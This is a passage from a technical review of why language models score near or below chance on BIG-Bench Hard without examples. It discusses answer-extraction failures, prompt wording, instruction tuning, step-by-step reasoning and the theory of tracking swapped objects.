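| Hyperbaton | 55.6 | 62.4 | 55.2 | 58.8 |
| Snarks | 65.7 | 76.4 | 71.3 | 62.9 |

Across all nine models, 18 of the 72 results on these tasks fall below the range expected from guessing, compared with about two that would do so by chance. None of the 18 come from ChatGPT, GPT-4 or Orca 1.

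All 18 come from the six tasks whose answers are single words, such as "yes", "False" or "invalid", and none from hyperbaton or snarks, where the model picks one of two sentences. This suggests an extraction problem, since a letter in front of a sentence is probably easier to find than a "no" somewhere in a paragraph. But the six tasks also test different skills from the other two, which could also explain the pattern.

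WizardLM-13B's score of zero on formal fallacies is stronger evidence that some of its replies contained no readable answer. If all of them had contained one, swapping "valid" and "invalid" would have given a perfect score. GPT-4 scored only 58.8% on the same questions, so it is hard to believe that a 13-billion-parameter model could separate valid from invalid arguments perfectly and then always report the opposite.

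### Estimating the unread answers

A score from answer extraction is the product of two quantities:

score = r × a

Here r is the share of replies in which the program finds an answer, and a is the accuracy on those replies. A low value of either can cause a low score.

Orca-2-13B shows how much r might matter. On the same formal fallacies questions, it scored 10.8% with an empty system message and 50.8% with one describing it as a cautious assistant that carefully follows instructions. If the model was guessing both times (a = 0.5), r was about 22% with the empty message and close to 100% with the other. The whole 40-point gain could therefore come from more replies being readable, without any improvement in logic. Orca-2-7B also rose, from 32.8% to 51.6%.

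The cautious message may have helped because it appeared in much of Orca 2's training data, where Mitra and colleagues had used it to replace more detailed instructions. But with the same message, Orca-2-13B fell from 46.0% to 32.4% on web of lies and also did worse on all three sizes of the tracking task. Gains on other tasks offset these losses, so its BBH average barely changed, from 50.2% to 50.0%.

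Mitra and colleagues measured r, which they call "format-OK", as the percentage of replies from which their program could extract an answer. They accept that better extraction rules could raise every model's score. But their BBH tables list only accuracy, so the values of r above are estimates that depend on the assumption of guessing.

How reliably a model follows a requested format seems to depend on the task, so a rate measured on another test can't be used for BBH. On ToxiGen, where models rate how toxic a statement is, the LLaMA-2, WizardLM and Orca 2 models gave the requested format more than 96% of the time, and Orca 1 did so only 79% of the time. Yet Orca 1 has no scores below the guessing range on BBH's two-option tasks, while WizardLM-13B has four.

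The scores also don't show what the unread replies contained. The model may have chosen an option in words the program didn't recognise, which is a fault in the scoring, or it may have failed to answer, either by refusing or by discussing the question without choosing. On a separate test of helpful, honest and harmless answers, Mitra and colleagues found that LLaMA-2-Chat models sometimes refused. These models and the Orca 2 models with the cautious message also tended to give open-ended replies to some questions, especially long ones.

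*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* gives more direct evidence. It attributes most scores below the chance rate to models that couldn't finish within their output limit; their text degenerated and never reached a final answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash hit its limit on a quarter of the harder tracking questions. The scoring program correctly found no answer in those replies, although a longer limit or a shorter method might have produced one.

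### The effect on averages

We can roughly estimate how this affects a model's BBH average by replacing each two-option score below the guessing range with 50%. WizardLM-13B's average over the 23 subsets then rises from 38% to 45%, and LLaMA-2-Chat-13B's from 34% to 40%. The averages of ChatGPT and GPT-4 don't change.

The replacement also changes comparisons between models. WizardLM-13B trails LLaMA-2-Chat-70B by about six points on the original scores, but by about one point after the same replacement for both. This adjustment gives the models credit only for guessing, so it would be too small if their unread replies contained good answers and too large if they contained no answer.

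### What the missing examples would have shown

The prompt can also lower a score even when every reply is readable. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* notes that some BBH tasks, most clearly disambiguation, become slightly ambiguous without solved examples.

Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 42.0% on this task without examples, not far above chance. It chose "ambiguous" too often. Given "Alex told us that they could not meet", it replied that "they" could mean Alex or some group that the sentence doesn't mention. That reading is defensible, and some of the answers in the key are disputable. But the instruction also doesn't specify how much doubt makes a sentence ambiguous. Solved examples would show that the correct answer is often the more plausible reading, even when another is possible.

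The original instruction asks the model to explain what the pronoun refers to or state that it is ambiguous. The researchers instead asked the model to try to work out the reference from the context, and to answer "ambiguous" only if it could not. In several cases, this change was enough for Gemini to pick the answer marked correct in the answer key.

They didn't report a new score for the whole task, so the size of the effect is unknown. The new wording also discourages the model from answering "ambiguous", which could lower its score on sentences where that is the right answer. Still, the result supports the earlier suspicion that GPT-4 did badly on this task because it called pronouns ambiguous too readily.

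The same researchers gave more detailed instructions in the tasks they wrote themselves. For questions about causes, they tell the model to answer as most people would, and to reply "ambiguous" if people would split about evenly. In one of their logic tasks, they explain when to answer "proved", "disproved" or "unknown".

### Unfamiliar wordings of the same instruction

Even a clear instruction can lower accuracy if its wording differs from what the model saw in training. *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (Sun, Shaib and Wallace, 2023) measures this by comparing instructions from the collections used to train the models with 319 written by 36 graduate students in language processing. The students wrote the instructions they would give an instruction-tuned model.

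Sun and colleagues took their test questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 57 subjects, and from 14 tasks in BIG-Bench Lite, a 24-task subset of BIG-Bench. Their main comparison covered five models with 3 to 13 billion parameters: two versions of Flan-T5, two of Alpaca, and T0++. They scored the models by the probability each assigned to the answer options, so failures to extract an answer from the model's text can't explain their results.

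All five models did worse overall with the unfamiliar wordings, but the paper is inconsistent about how much worse. Its text puts the average drop at more than five points, while its main results table shows overall drops of 2.2 to 5.6 points, with a mean of 3.8. The discrepancy is larger for the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5, whose drop is 6.9 points in the introduction and 2.2 in the table.

The drops also vary widely around the average, depending on the kind of task. On MMLU no model lost more than 2.2 points, possibly because the students' instructions for it closely resembled those in the training data. On tasks that involve sorting a text into one of several categories, Alpaca-7B fell from 32.1% to 16.4%. On two-option tasks, T0++ fell from 66.1% to 54.7%, or from 0.32 to 0.09 after correction for guessing. A drop that large could make a model that can partly do a task appear to be guessing.

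A further experiment makes it less likely that the students' instructions led to lower scores only because they were worse written. On seven BIG-Bench datasets, the larger Flan-T5 did better on average with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with an unfamiliar one for the right task, as long as the wrong task had the same answer format. The model seems to have relied more on having seen the wording before than on what the instruction meant.

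The performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar wordings didn't clearly shrink as Flan-T5 grew from 80 million to 11 billion parameters, though adding solved examples reduced it slightly. Sun and colleagues didn't test BBH itself or any model as large as GPT-3, so their figures can't simply be subtracted from the BBH scores of later systems.

### Searching for a better prompt

In *Beyond Magic Words*, Wan, Fu and colleagues (2025) looked for prompts that would raise scores on a school mathematics test and three BBH tasks: object counting, temporal sequences and tracking five objects. Their method, TARE, searches for a prompt that works well and keeps working after small changes in wording.

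In each round, a language model rewrites the current prompt in several ways that keep its meaning. The program tests these versions and finds the worst. A language model then uses the errors from that version to suggest improved prompts, and the program keeps the candidate whose own worst rewording does best. If L(p′) is the error rate with prompt p′, and B(p) is the set of close rewordings of p, the aim is to find

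min over p of [ max over p′ in B(p) of L(p′) ]

A variant called ATARE also estimates which parts of the prompt are most sensitive and changes those parts less.

The gains depended heavily on the model. On five-object tracking, Llama 3 8B scored 50.0% with a standard zero-shot prompt that asked for step-by-step answers. With ATARE, it reached 67.7% when GPT-4o did the rewriting and 78.5% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. An existing search method that doesn't test rewordings reached 64.5% with Claude, so about half of the 28.5-point gain didn't require the new method. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 99.0% on the same task with every prompt, including the standard one.

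These gains may not all come from better tracking. Wan and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly, so a prompt could raise the score by getting the model to format its answer correctly. In their worked example for object counting, the error measure depends only on whether the reply has the required format. The results also compare a standard prompt with an optimised one, which shows how much room for improvement the standard prompt left, but not how much accuracy a model would lose if someone paraphrased its instructions.

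### Are most of the failures artefacts?

An artefact here is a low score caused by the test procedure, not by the model's reasoning. The claim that most zero-shot failures on BBH are artefacts fits scores far below chance well, but it fits scores near chance less well because a model that guesses in a readable format would get those too.

A score near 50% doesn't prove that the program could read the answers, though. GPT-4's 51.6% on web of lies could mean that the program found an answer in only 55% of the replies and that 94% of those answers were right. But GPT-4 scored 86.4% on navigate, which also has yes-or-no answers, so the program must have found an answer in at least 86.4% of those replies. If the same was true for web of lies, GPT-4's accuracy on the readable replies was at most 60%. By the same reasoning, ChatGPT's 90.4% on Boolean expressions means that its accuracy on readable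 web of lies replies was at most 52%. Both limits assume that a model's replies are about as readable on one task as on another, which is plausible for these two models but clearly false for WizardLM-13B.

Scores on formal fallacies also suggest that the difficulty is real. ChatGPT scored 50.8% and Orca 1 scored 52.0%, while the two Orca 2 models scored 50.8% and 51.6% with the cautious message. Unread replies could lower otherwise good scores, but they wouldn't explain why all four are so close to 50%. Guessing is a simpler explanation. The cautious message seems to have fixed one problem for the Orca 2 models and exposed another, since it raised their scores only to the level of guessing.

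Disambiguation is the main exception among the scores near chance. Gemini's answers there were readable, and a small change in the instruction corrected several of them. No comparable change of wording was found for web of lies or formal fallacies in these experiments, and the one system message that Mitra and colleagues tried on both tasks didn't raise either Orca 2 model above the guessing range.

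## Do instruction tuning and step-by-step answers remove the difficulty?

Instruction tuning and step-by-step answers remove the difficulty on some tasks, including web of lies, where GPT-4 scored no better than guessing. Flan-PaLM, Google's instruction-tuned version of PaLM, got every web of lies question right after reading three solved examples with written reasoning, but scored 59.6% when the examples gave only the answers. However, adding the reasoning made Flan-PaLM worse at resolving pronouns and spotting funny band names, and a small version of the model lost more accuracy than it gained.

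### Tuning, examples and steps

Instruction tuning changes the model, solved examples change the prompt, and written steps change the response. Developers can make each change separately, but many published comparisons combine two of them.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, tested the effects of examples and written steps separately on OpenAI's text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned GPT-3. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, the model scored 17.7% with neither, 33.8% with eight examples that gave only answers, 78.7% with the sentence "Let's think step by step" and no examples, and 93.0% with eight examples that included written reasoning. Most of the gain came from the steps. However, MultiArith isn't part of BBH, and arithmetic is unusually well suited to written working.

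The exact wording matters less than whether it gets the model to reason. Kojima and colleagues tried 16 phrases on the same problems. "Let's think about this logically" gave a score of 74.5%, while "Don't think. Just feel." and "Abrakadabra!" barely changed the score.

### What instruction tuning adds

In *The CoT Collection* (2023), Kim, Joo and colleagues tested several models on all 27 BBH subsets without examples. T5-LM, a 3-billion-parameter model with no instruction tuning, averaged 27.0% with direct answers. Random guessing would average about 26%, since it would score almost nothing on the four free-answer tasks. Flan-T5, which Google made by tuning the same model on a large collection of instructions, averaged 37.1%.

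The choice of training data made a big difference. T0 and Tk-Instruct, two models of the same size tuned on other collections, averaged only 27.5% and 29.9%. Kim and colleagues scored the multiple-choice tasks by the probability each model assigned to the options, so Flan-T5's lead on those tasks can't come from more readable replies.

Three of the 13-billion-parameter models that Mitra and colleagues tested, Orca 2, LLaMA-2-Chat and WizardLM, start from the same LLaMA-2 base. Orca 2's BBH average was 16 points above LLaMA-2-Chat's and 12 above WizardLM's. After the earlier adjustment for unreadable replies, the leads are 12 and 7 points. These are still large differences for models with the same base, but they only compare one kind of tuning with another, because the comparison includes no untuned LLaMA-2.

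### Learning from explanations

Orca 2's training builds on explanation tuning, which Microsoft introduced with Orca 1. A larger model such as GPT-4 receives a task and a system message like "think step-by-step", then writes a detailed answer. The smaller model learns to produce that answer from the same message and task. Ordinary instruction tuning often uses short answers that leave out the reasoning.

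Orca 2 adds prompt erasure. The smaller model trains on the larger model's answers, but the cautious system message replaces the detailed instructions the larger model received. The smaller model therefore has to learn which method suits a task as well as how to carry it out.

Mitra and colleagues illustrate this with the task of putting five sentences of a story in order. GPT-4 got it wrong without special instructions. It succeeded when instructed in the system message to identify the theme, look for causes and effects, choose an opening sentence and then arrange the rest. A model trained with prompt erasure would be given GPT-4's working and correct answer, but not the instructions that led to them.

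Explanation tuning may account for more of Orca 2's lead than prompt erasure. Orca 1, which had no prompt erasure and an older base model, already averaged 47.8%. But Orca 2 also learned from millions of answers by ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Mitra and colleagues report no BBH scores for a version trained on the same data without erasure. We therefore can't tell from their results how much of the lead comes from the method and how much from the amount and quality of the data.

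### Training on the benchmark's own tasks

Of the gains from training, the largest came from practice on the test tasks themselves. *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* introduces Hindsight Instruction Relabeling, a way to learn from wrong answers as well as right ones. The model answers a question and a script checks the result. If the answer is wrong, the script replaces the original instruction with one that the answer satisfies, which in effect asks for a wrong answer. The model then trains on the new instruction paired with its original answer.

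The researchers applied this to Flan-T5-large on 12 BIG-Bench tasks, all of which are also BBH subsets. The average rose from 26.8% to 67.7%. Some of the individual changes were dramatic:

| Subset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking, 3 objects | 29.3 | 100.0 |
| Tracking, 5 objects | 15.6 | 61.2 |
| Tracking, 7 objects | 6.6 | 42.6 |
| Geometric shapes | 9.7 | 90.3 |
| Date understanding | 35.1 | 98.0 |
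| Penguins in a table | 46.7 | 53.0 |
| Word sorting | 1.1 | 3.4 |

This gain is not zero-shot generalisation, because the researchers trained the model on 80% of each task's questions and tested it on the other 20%. The test prompt contained no solved examples, but the model had already been trained on the same task with feedback on its answers. The scores show that a fairly small model can learn to answer these questions, but they don't show that training on other instructions would teach it to.

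These results also don't show that the model learned a general method for following swaps. A smaller model, Flan-T5-base, reached 68.3% on seven-object tracking after the same training but only 36.8% on the five-object version. A general method should work at least as well with fewer objects.

### Steps after solved examples

The best-known early success of step-by-step answers on BBH used solved examples. Zollicoffer and colleagues recount that Codex beat the average human rater on 17 of the 23 tasks when given three examples with reasoning for each task. This doesn't settle the zero-shot question, because the examples prompt the model to write out its reasoning and also show it a method for the task, the form of the answer and unwritten conventions, such as how much doubt makes a pronoun ambiguous.

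*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (Wei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) reports results for Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned model, at several sizes. Each prompt contained three examples, and the prompts differed only in whether the examples gave reasoning or just answers. The table shows some of the scores, in per cent.

| Task | 8B direct | 8B steps | 62B direct | 62B steps | 540B direct | 540B steps |
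|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web of lies | 51.6 | 49.6 | 48.4 | 89.6 | 59.6 | 100.0 |
| Tracking, 3 objects | 33.2 | 32.0 | 22.4 | 32.8 | 32.4 | 64.0 |
| Tracking, 7 objects | 16.4 | 14.8 | 14.8 | 20.8 | 23.6 | 36.0 |
| Object counting | 32.0 | 29.2 | 51.2 | 48.8 | 55.6 | 88.4 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 32.8 |
| Disambiguation QA | 58.0 | 39.2 | 69.2 | 26.4 | 76.0 | 64.8 |
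| Ruin names | 42.4 | 28.0 | 64.0 | 48.4 | 80.8 | 63.2 |
| **Average of all 27** | 36.2 | 30.5 | 47.1 | 44.9 | 57.8 | 65.8 |

When answering directly, the largest model scored at about chance on three-object tracking and got almost no multistep arithmetic right, despite having 540 billion parameters, instruction tuning and three examples in the prompt. Writing out the steps improved its results greatly on both tasks, but it still got about a third of the three-object questions and two thirds of the arithmetic questions wrong.

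Whether steps help depends on more than model size. Wei and colleagues also tested a 62-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM whose base model was trained on more text, 1.3 trillion word fragments instead of 780 billion. With steps, its average rose from 50.5% to 54.4%, while the average of the ordinary 62-billion-parameter model fell. On formal fallacies, the two models scored 55.2% and 48.8% with steps, which is within the range expected from guessing.

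Some of the small model's losses probably come from unreadable replies. When answering step by step, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0% on translation errors and 32.8% on hyperbaton, a two-option task where guessing would score about 50%.

The pattern is clearer after symbol tuning, Wei and colleagues' method of training a model on examples with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". The symbol-tuned 8-billion-parameter model averaged 33.0% with direct answers and only 17.7% with step-by-step answers. Wei and colleagues say the cause of this drop is unclear. But the model scored 2.8% on navigate and 3.6% on web of lies, again worse than guessing, so many of its replies probably contained no usable answer.

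Step-by-step answers lowered scores on disambiguation and ruin names for all three model sizes in the table. The largest model scored well above guessing on both tasks with or without steps, so unreadable replies are a less obvious explanation for its drop. Writing out reasons may be a poor way to judge which reading of a sentence is more natural or which misspelling is funnier.

### Steps without solved examples

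Kojima and colleagues tested two BBH tasks without examples. On three-object tracking, adding "Let's think step by step" raised text-davinci-002's accuracy from 31.3% to 52.4%. Corrected for guessing, its score rose from about −0.03 to 0.29. The same prompt raised accuracy on date understanding from 49.3% to 67.5%.

Their procedure uses two prompts. The first asks the question and adds the sentence about thinking step by step. The second feeds the resulting text back to the model and adds a phrase such as "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is". A program then takes the first capital letter as the answer. The direct-answer condition uses a similar closing phrase, so the model gets help producing a readable answer in both conditions.

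The closing phrase can still distort the comparison. In another of the paper's tests, a coin starts heads up, four people each flip it or leave it alone, and the model has to say whether it is still heads up. The direct score was 12.8% with one closing phrase and 53.8% with another, so the gain from answering step by step was 79 points with the first phrase and 34 with the second. On three-object tracking, the two phrases gave nearly the same gain, 21 and 23 points, which makes that result more trustworthy.

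The coin test is also the closest zero-shot evidence on web of lies. Each person in the coin puzzle keeps or reverses the coin's current state, just as each speaker in web of lies keeps or reverses the previous speaker's truth value. Four coin flips match the four links in Kearns's example. With the same closing phrase, text-davinci-002 scored 53.8% when answering directly and 87.8% when answering step by step. The coin puzzle is easier to read, so the score might be lower on web of lies, but a model doesn't seem to need solved examples to follow a chain of this length.

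Kim and colleagues provide a wider but less encouraging test, covering all 27 subsets without examples. The averages, in per cent, are:

| Model | Direct | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| T5-LM, 3B | 27.0 | 26.7 |
| Flan-T5, 3B | 37.1 | 34.1 |
| Flan-T5, 11B | 41.0 | 38.6 |
| CoT-T5, 3B | 36.2 | 38.4 |
| CoT-T5, 11B | 42.6 | 42.2 |
| GPT-3, 175B | 33.6 | 38.3 |

GPT-3, which had no instruction tuning, scored higher when it answered step by step, while both instruction-tuned Flan-T5 models scored two or three points lower. Small models such as Flan-T5 often wrote no reasoning when asked to think step by step, so Kim and colleagues forced every model to write at least eight tokens (words or word fragments) before choosing an answer. Eight tokens may be only half a sentence, so the scores in the "steps" column don't always reflect real reasoning.

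Kim and colleagues tried to solve this problem by training Flan-T5 further on 1.84 million explanations for 1,060 tasks, which produced CoT-T5. Codex wrote the explanations after seeing the correct answers, which is easier than solving the problems. The variety of tasks mattered more than the number of explanations, since training on 10,000 explanations spread over all the tasks produced better BBH scores than training on 180,000 from only nine.

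After the training, writing out steps lowered the 11-billion-parameter model's average score much less than before, but still did not raise it. Scores on individual tasks changed by large amounts in both directions. Steps raised CoT-T5-11B from 31.2% to 41.8% on three-object tracking and from 10.4% to 22.0% on geometric shapes, but lowered it from 75.0% to 55.4% on three-object logical deduction.

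Longer reasoning may help models that can already write useful steps. *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models* (2024) extends the usual prompt to "Let's think step by step, you must think more steps" and reports better zero-shot results. But Kojima and colleagues found that on arithmetic problems, text-davinci-002 sometimes reached the right answer, kept reasoning and changed it to a wrong one.

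### Steps that nobody requested

A model may reason step by step even without chain-of-thought prompting. Mitra and colleagues give several models a story in which John puts a ball in a box and leaves, then Mark moves it to a basket and leaves too. They ask where each thinks the ball is when they return. The question doesn't ask for reasoning, but Orca-2-13B starts with "Let's analyze the situation step by step", lists the events and only then answers. LLaMA-2-Chat-13B also produces a numbered list of reasons, but it gives its answer first, so the list can't have helped it find the answer.

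Unrequested steps might explain why GPT-4's scores on individual tasks differ widely between two sets of results. Kim and colleagues reprint zero-shot results from earlier work and label them as direct answers. These average 67.4% over the 23 multiple-choice subsets, close to the 69.0% in Mitra and colleagues' run. However, five-object tracking is 25.2% in the earlier results and 60.0% in the later ones, and navigate is 68.8% and 86.4%. Other scores are lower in the later run, with disambiguation dropping from 69.2% to 40.4% and ruin names from 89.1% to 75.6%.

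Flan-PaLM 540B's scores moved in the same direction on all four of these tasks when it wrote out steps. GPT-4 may therefore have written out its reasoning more often in the later run, which would also give it more chances to conclude wrongly that a pronoun is ambiguous. The match isn't complete, because GPT-4 improved on Boolean expressions, where writing out steps lowered Flan-PaLM's score, and stayed at about 50% on web of lies. A different version of GPT-4 or a different prompt could also explain the changes. Researchers could settle the question by reading GPT-4's replies, but not from the published scores alone.

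### Does the reasoning in the examples have to be right?

In an experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues, replacing the sound reasoning in solved examples with nonsense barely reduced the benefit, which suggests that models don't learn to reason by copying the examples' logic. Codex gave an answer on almost every task whether the examples contained sound reasoning, nonsense or bare answers, so the gain over direct answers doesn't come mainly from more replies being readable.

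The invalid examples still contained some sound reasoning. The one for Boolean expressions begins with correct rules about brackets and the order of operations. It then uses a false claim, that English doesn't permit multiple negatives, to simplify part of the formula. The remaining steps are orderly and reach the right answer. A model could ignore the false step and still learn from this example to break a formula into parts and work from the inside out.

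More importantly, the experiment varied the reasoning in the prompt, not the reasoning that Codex then wrote. Codex may have produced a good argument after a bad one in the prompt. The finding therefore doesn't show that a model's own steps can be wrong without affecting the answer, but it is evidence against the idea that examples teach models logic. The zero-shot results are also evidence against that idea, because "Let's think step by step" contains no logic to copy, yet it raised text-davinci-002 well above guessing on three-object tracking.

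Kojima and colleagues found that unsuitable examples can be worse than no examples. When text-davinci-002 was given worked examples from a common-sense quiz, it scored 27.0% on MultiArith, compared with 78.7% with the step-by-step sentence alone. On AQUA-RAT, a mathematics test with the same multiple-choice format as the quiz, the examples lowered the score much less, from 33.5% to 31.9%. Examples seem to strongly convey the form of an answer, which can lower accuracy when that form doesn't suit the task.

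The gains also depend on the task. Schaeffer and colleagues note that Codex's high average with step-by-step answers came from large improvements on the algorithmic tasks, while the language tasks showed small gains and some losses. Flan-PaLM's results agree with this. Written steps let a model record intermediate results, such as who holds which ball after each swap, but a question about humour may have no useful ones to record.

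### Newer models

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that step-by-step answers are enough for some models but not for others. In Wan and colleagues' tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro tracked five objects almost perfectly with the standard step-by-step prompt, but Llama 3 8B did not. The tests had no direct-answer condition, so it is unclear how much of Gemini's success came from the steps.

In 2026, Zollicoffer and colleagues used a similar prompt on the tracking task with five models of at least 27 billion parameters, including Llama 3 70B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. They sampled ten responses to each question to test methods for detecting faulty reasoning, and did not report the models' accuracy. But their measure of a detector's success requires both right and wrong answers, so each model must have made some mistakes despite writing out its steps.

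Performance without step-by-step reasoning is also becoming harder to test. Reasoning models such as GPT-OSS-120B work through a problem at length before answering, so a prompt that asks for only the answer may shorten the visible reply without removing the reasoning.

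## Why is it hard to track objects that change hands?

Tracking shuffled objects is hard because the order of the swaps matters and the answer often depends on swaps that never mention the person in the question. A model that writes out who holds what after every swap can make one small change at a time, while a model that answers directly has to combine all the swaps before it produces the first word. Small networks have learned to follow 100 rearrangements in a row after special training, so the low scores seem to reflect what models learn from ordinary text more than what they can compute.

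### A game with five balls

A question with N people and N objects has N swaps, according to Zollicoffer and colleagues. The answer is the object one person holds at the end. The table shows a game with five balls.

| After this swap | Alice | Bob | Claire | Dave | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | red | blue | green | yellow | white |
| Alice and Bob | blue | red | green | yellow | white |
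| Bob and Dave | blue | yellow | green | red | white |
| Claire and Eve | blue | yellow | white | red | green |
| Dave and Eve | blue | yellow | white | green | red |
| Alice and Claire | white | yellow | blue | green | red |

Eve ends up with the red ball. It went from Alice to Bob, from Bob to Dave and from Dave to Eve, so two of the three swaps that brought it to her don't mention her. Her swap with Claire doesn't affect the answer, because she then gives away the ball she got from Claire.

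A model that followed only the swaps naming Eve would answer "yellow". It would give her Claire's green ball, then exchange that for the yellow ball Dave had at the start, even though Dave had already passed it to Bob. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* reports this kind of error on its longer version of the task, where some models treated swaps between other people as irrelevant.

Working backwards is quicker. Eve got her ball from Dave, who got it from Bob, who got it from Alice, who started with red. You only have to remember one name at a time instead of the positions of five balls. But the question comes after the swaps, so a model reading from left to right doesn't know whose ball to follow when it reads them.

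Larger games have more swaps, but the object in question still changes hands only twice on average. A game with N objects has N swaps, and each swap moves two objects, which makes 2N moves, or two per object. In the game above, the red ball moves three times, the yellow ball once and the others twice. The constant average may be why the chance-corrected scores of ChatGPT and GPT-4 hardly changed with the size of the game in the 2023 comparison.

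In the three-object game, some bad strategies score as well as guessing. Three swaps among three people always leave one person with the object they started with, so a model that ignored the swaps and named the starting object would be right a third of the time. A model that followed only the swaps naming the person in question would be right in four of the twelve sequences the rules permit, again a third. LLaMA-2-Chat-70B's score of 31.2% could therefore come from guessing or from either of these strategies. Researchers could tell them apart by looking at the wrong answers, because each strategy leads to a particular one.

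### Combining swaps

Mathematicians call a rearrangement of a fixed set of objects a permutation, and a swap is a permutation that exchanges two of them. If a₁ is the first swap and a₂ the second, a₁a₂ means doing one and then the other. The result of T swaps is

s = a₁a₂ … a_T

The order of the swaps usually matters. If Bob and Dave had swapped before Alice and Bob did, Eve would have ended up with the blue ball. The swaps can still be grouped without changing the result, because (a₁a₂)(a₃a₄) gives the same result as applying the four swaps one by one.

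In the example, the first two swaps combine into one rule: Alice gets Bob's ball, Bob gets Dave's and Dave gets Alice's. The next two combine into a second: Claire gets Eve's ball, Dave gets Claire's and Eve gets Dave's. A network can compute both rules at the same time, without knowing the colour of any ball. When the rules are applied in order, Eve gets the ball Dave held after the first two swaps, which was originally Alice's. In the fifth swap, Alice and Claire exchange the balls they hold at that point.

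This takes three rounds instead of five steps. In general, T swaps need about log₂ T (rounded up) rounds, so three swaps take two rounds, five or seven take three, and 100 take seven.

The number of swaps matters because all the language models discussed here are transformers or close relatives, which process text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can combine information from different places in the text and pass the result to the next layer. The model makes one pass through these layers before it writes the first word of a direct answer, however many swaps the question contains.

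Writing out the steps gets around this limit. Once the model has written "Dave: red", it can read that back instead of working out again how Dave got the ball, so it only needs to apply the next swap. Each new word also gets its own pass through all the layers, so a longer answer allows more computation.

### What the theory rules out

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) summarises theoretical results on how many layers this problem needs, which depends on the number of objects. With three objects, a fixed number of layers is enough for a sequence of any length, because the network can count instead of tracking the objects step by step. It needs to compute whether the number of swaps is odd or even, and how far the three objects have rotated, which it can count in a cycle of three.

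No known method lets a transformer with a fixed number of layers directly track five objects through sequences of every length. In 1986, Barrington showed that tracking five or more objects is as hard as any problem in a class called NC¹, which includes evaluating Boolean expressions. Circuits can solve these problems with a depth that grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Merrill and Sabharwal placed transformers with a fixed number of layers in a class called TC⁰, which theorists generally believe is smaller than NC¹. If it is smaller, no such method exists.

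Li and colleagues credit Liu and colleagues, and Merrill and Sabharwal, with the theoretical result that the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the length of the sequence. Liu and colleagues call such constructions shortcuts because they replace a long series of steps with far fewer layers.

These theorems concern sequences that can grow without limit, but BBH questions have at most seven swaps. A network can combine seven swaps in three rounds, and large language models have dozens of layers. For the three-object game, a network could memorise all twelve permitted sequences. The theorems therefore don't show that any BBH question is unsolvable without written steps.

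The scores also don't show the theory's dividing line between three and five objects. GPT-4's chance-corrected score was slightly higher with five objects than with three. Limited depth may explain why models that answer directly eventually fail as the sequence of swaps gets longer, but it doesn't explain well why they fail on only a few swaps.

The number of dependent moves can also matter more than the length of the text. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024) uses this idea to make a harder version of a task in which objects move between boxes. The harder version has 32 operations instead of 12 and fills only half the boxes, so each object moves more often. This adds difficulty because a model must know the result of one move before it can work out the next.

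### What small networks can learn

Li and colleagues tested whether transformers can learn to combine rearrangements. They generated a million sequences, each with 100 rearrangements of three or five objects, and used 90% of them for training. Most of the models started from Pythia-160M, which has 160 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as GPT-3. The models had to predict the order of the objects after every rearrangement without writing any reasoning.

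The models learned to do this almost perfectly up to about the length they had trained on, but their accuracy dropped steeply on longer sequences. So a small transformer can follow far longer sequences than BBH's when it answers directly. However, the experiment represented each permutation as a single symbol, whereas a model answering BBH questions has to extract the swaps from sentences.

The researchers used probing and patching to find out how the models tracked the arrangement. In probing, they trained a simple classifier to read the current arrangement from the network's internal activity at each layer. In patching, they changed the first permutation in a sequence, then copied activity from the original run into the changed run to see when this restored the original answer.

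Both methods Li and colleagues used suggested that the length of sequence the network had solved doubled with each layer, as it would if the network combined neighbouring groups of steps. They found no evidence that it tracked one step per layer, which would have increased the length by only one each time.

Some models combined this method with a heuristic. They first computed whether the total rearrangement takes an odd or even number of swaps, which rules out half the possible arrangements, and then combined groups to find the correct one among those left. Models that used the heuristic tended to do worse on longer sequences, and even the order of the training data could determine whether a model learned the heuristic.

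The parity heuristic would not help on BBH. Its games have three, five or seven swaps, so the final arrangement is always an odd permutation of the starting one. With five objects, this cuts the possible arrangements from 120 to 60, but each player is still equally likely to hold any of the five.

### Objects in boxes

Models trained mainly on ordinary text seem to learn much less about tracking. Kim and Schuster (2023) tested this in *Entity Tracking in Language Models* with seven boxes that each hold up to three everyday objects. The text describes the boxes' contents and then up to 12 operations that put an object in a box, remove it or move it to another box. The model has to list a box's contents and gets credit only if it names every object in the box and no others.

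Kim and Schuster separated boxes whose contents had changed from boxes that ended up as they began, because a model can get the unchanged ones right by copying their initial contents. They had reanalysed an earlier study in which a probe seemed to recover about three quarters of object states from a model's activity. The probe's accuracy was 86.8% on cases that a simple shortcut could solve, but only 3.1% on the rest.

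In one test, models had to say what was in a box after a series of operations, with two solved examples in each prompt. Flan-T5 mostly repeated the starting contents and was almost always wrong about boxes whose contents had changed. GPT-3 also failed on these boxes. Only GPT-3.5 consistently beat a baseline that picked from objects mentioned alongside the box, and it still got more than a quarter of boxes right after seven operations had affected them.

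As shown above, Flan-T5's tendency would produce a chance-level score on BBH's three-object game. Flan-T5-large scored 29.3% on it before Hindsight training, which is consistent with this explanation but equally consistent with guessing.

Instruction tuning didn't explain the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Two GPT-3 versions with instruction tuning still failed, while a GPT-3.5 version without it succeeded. Unlike the GPT-3 models, the GPT-3.5 models had trained on large amounts of computer code. Kim and Schuster speculate that code teaches tracking because writing a working program requires keeping track of what each variable holds. But OpenAI published little about these models, so they may have differed in other ways too.

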